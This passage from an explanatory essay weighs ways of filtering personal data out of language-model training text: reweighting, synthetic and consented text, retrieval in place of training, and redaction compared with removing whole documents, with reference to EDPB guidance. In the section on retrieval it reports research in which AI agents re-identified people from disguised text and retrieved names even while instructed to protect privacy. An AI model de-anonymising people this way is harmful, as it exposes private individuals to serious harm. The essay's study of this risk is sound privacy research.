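"Woman" had fallen by about 9% relative to "man" before weighting, and afterwards the two words were within about 2% of their original ratio. Their individual reductions were then 1% and −1% (a slight increase), but the post mixes up the order of the words, so it is unclear which figure belongs to which. Fine-tuning the filtered model with these weights also brought its pictures much closer to the unfiltered model's on the examples where OpenAI had found a bias.

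This is good evidence that weighting can repair a skew in how often a group appears, but weaker evidence that it would work for text about unions. The filter had left most pictures of women in the data, whereas a rule that excludes union members' forums may leave almost nothing written by members. Weighting also cannot restore a fact that appeared only in a removed post.

The method's advantage over ordinary survey weights is that nobody has to label who belongs to which group. A similar classifier for text might give more weight to informal first-person accounts of work, even if they never mention a union. But the developer needs a sample of the unfiltered text to train it, and the EDPB wants special category data deleted immediately. Weighting would also increase the privacy risk for the few union members whose posts remain after filtering. A weight of 2 acts as if the document appeared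 twice, and OpenAI points out that duplication is strongly linked to memorisation.

OpenAI later relaxed its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for the worst material, according to its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). This enlarged the dataset and reduced the bias against generating images of women.

### Synthetic and consented text

Developers can also add text to replace what is missing. The EDPB recommends considering synthetic data before collecting personal data, and replacing real data with synthetic data after collection where feasible. For instance, a language model might write fictional accounts of nurses who join a union.

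Fictional accounts can still identify real people. For *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li had a language model write 822 interviews based on facts about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit, then removed direct identifiers. Thirty evaluators could not tell such interviews from real ones, and the best AI agents identified the person behind nearly half of the synthetic interviews. A developer who asks a model to rewrite the nurse's post could likewise leave the nurse identifiable. A prompt with no facts about a real person carries much less risk, but the output is also less likely to add anything new, because a model trained on filtered text cannot supply experiences that the filter removed.

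Some methods generate synthetic text under differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can influence the result. Krčo and colleagues call the results promising in simple settings, but say the method needs many documents and that stronger privacy makes the text less useful. Small groups would probably lose the most, because limiting each person's influence also tends to hide what only one person wrote down.

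Synthetic text can also overcorrect. In the experiment on text about AI, adding about 1% positive documents changed the model's behaviour more than removing 9% of the data had. A developer who commissions cheerful stories about unions could create a larger skew than the filter did.

Text from people who have agreed to its use avoids some of these problems. Developers can hardly obtain explicit consent for a web crawl, but they could for a small project. A patients' association or a union could invite members to contribute their experiences. The EDPB considers it feasible for a developer to inform the members of a closed group of 5,000 if it has their email addresses. A licence from a forum's owner is not enough, because the owner cannot consent for members to the use of their health data.

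However, volunteers are not a random sample. Suppose half of a union's members write documents with an average stance of +0.8 and half write documents averaging +0.2. If the enthusiasts consent to the use of 30% of their documents and the lukewarm members consent to 10%, the average rises from +0.5 to +0.65. Members who fear their employer may refuse, although their experiences may be the most useful to others in the same position. People can also withdraw their consent later, and developers cannot easily remove what a trained model has learned from their documents.

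### Looking documents up

Developers can also have a chatbot search for documents when someone asks a question instead of training the model on them, which makes the information much easier to delete. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) explains that a search engine can stop showing a page by changing its index, whereas a language model spreads what it has learned across its parameters. Google receives an average of 47,000 requests a month to remove web addresses from its results.

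This does not hide the nurse while her post is still online. Search also makes it easier to identify someone from a disguised text. All four models that Wen and Li tested both with and without search identified more people, and more reliably, when they could search. Instructing agents to protect privacy reduced their average accuracy from 75.1% to 21.6%, but in 37% of the answers that withheld a name, the agent had already retrieved it. The provider therefore needs to control what the system retrieves as well as what it tells the user.

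Looking up pages may be easier to justify legally than training. Under the EDPB's approach, relief from the full prohibition depends on resembling a search engine, and a system that looks up pages resembles one more closely than a training run does. The provider would still have to keep special category data out of the system's answers.

Search favours pages that rank highly and are open to everyone, so a union's official website may crowd out a members' forum that requires a login. Deletion is also uneven. Staufer cites approval rates of 48% to 97% for deletion requests about matters such as ethnicity and sexual orientation. The rates are only 3% to 34% for categories that include political and professional information and posts people wrote themselves, so the nurse could find her own post hard to remove.

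### The case for removing whole documents

Someone who puts privacy first can object that only removing the text before training really protects people, because developers cannot easily delete personal data from a trained model. Staufer explains that retraining without the data is expensive, that cheaper unlearning methods do not guarantee the data is gone, and that attackers can often recover what those methods were supposed to erase. A developer that has published its model's parameters also cannot recall the copies. If a redaction tool misses one clue, the nurse could lose her job, whereas leaving out her post would affect the model very little.

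Removing data by subject burdens the groups that the law means to protect. Losing one post about an illness or a union matters little, but a rule that removes all such posts leaves patients and union members with a chatbot that knows less about their lives. They did not choose to trade that knowledge for privacy, and most had never revealed anything about themselves. The captions from DALL·E 2 show that a filter with a reasonable purpose can make a group it was not aimed at appear less often in the data.

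Much of this disagreement depends on what happens to posts that a detector finds. If the detector misses the nurse's post, neither redaction nor document filtering protects her. If it finds the post and redaction disguises her completely, both protect her, but only redaction keeps her advice. Document filtering offers more protection only when the redacted post would still identify her. Excluding an entire forum also removes the posts that a detector would miss, which protects privacy better but loses the most text.

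The evidence does not yet show how often a model trained on redacted posts would expose someone. Re-identification experiments suggest that many redacted posts still contain enough clues, but they tested the posts themselves, not a model trained on them. Staufer tested 15 models on facts about 200 people and found that models memorised more about people with a larger presence on the web. This suggests that an ordinary nurse is less at risk than a well-known union representative. Regulators disagree about whether trained models contain personal data. The Hamburg and Danish authorities have argued that language models do not store it, while the EDPB holds that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous.

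Researchers could compare redaction with removal directly by training one model on redacted posts and another without those posts, then trying to extract protected facts from both and asking both the questions that patients and union members need answered. If the redacted model leaked hardly anything more and gave much better answers, the case for removing whole documents would weaken considerably. But if it exposed even a few people to serious harm, developers would still have to choose between a severe risk to those few and a smaller loss for many.

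The people concerned could make part of that choice themselves. The EDPB suggests that developers let people object before collection begins, for example through an opt-out list. The nurse could then decide whether her post is worth the risk. But to join the list, she would have to know about it and identify herself to the developer. The experiments with email addresses also suggest that removing her data could make someone else's details easier to extract.
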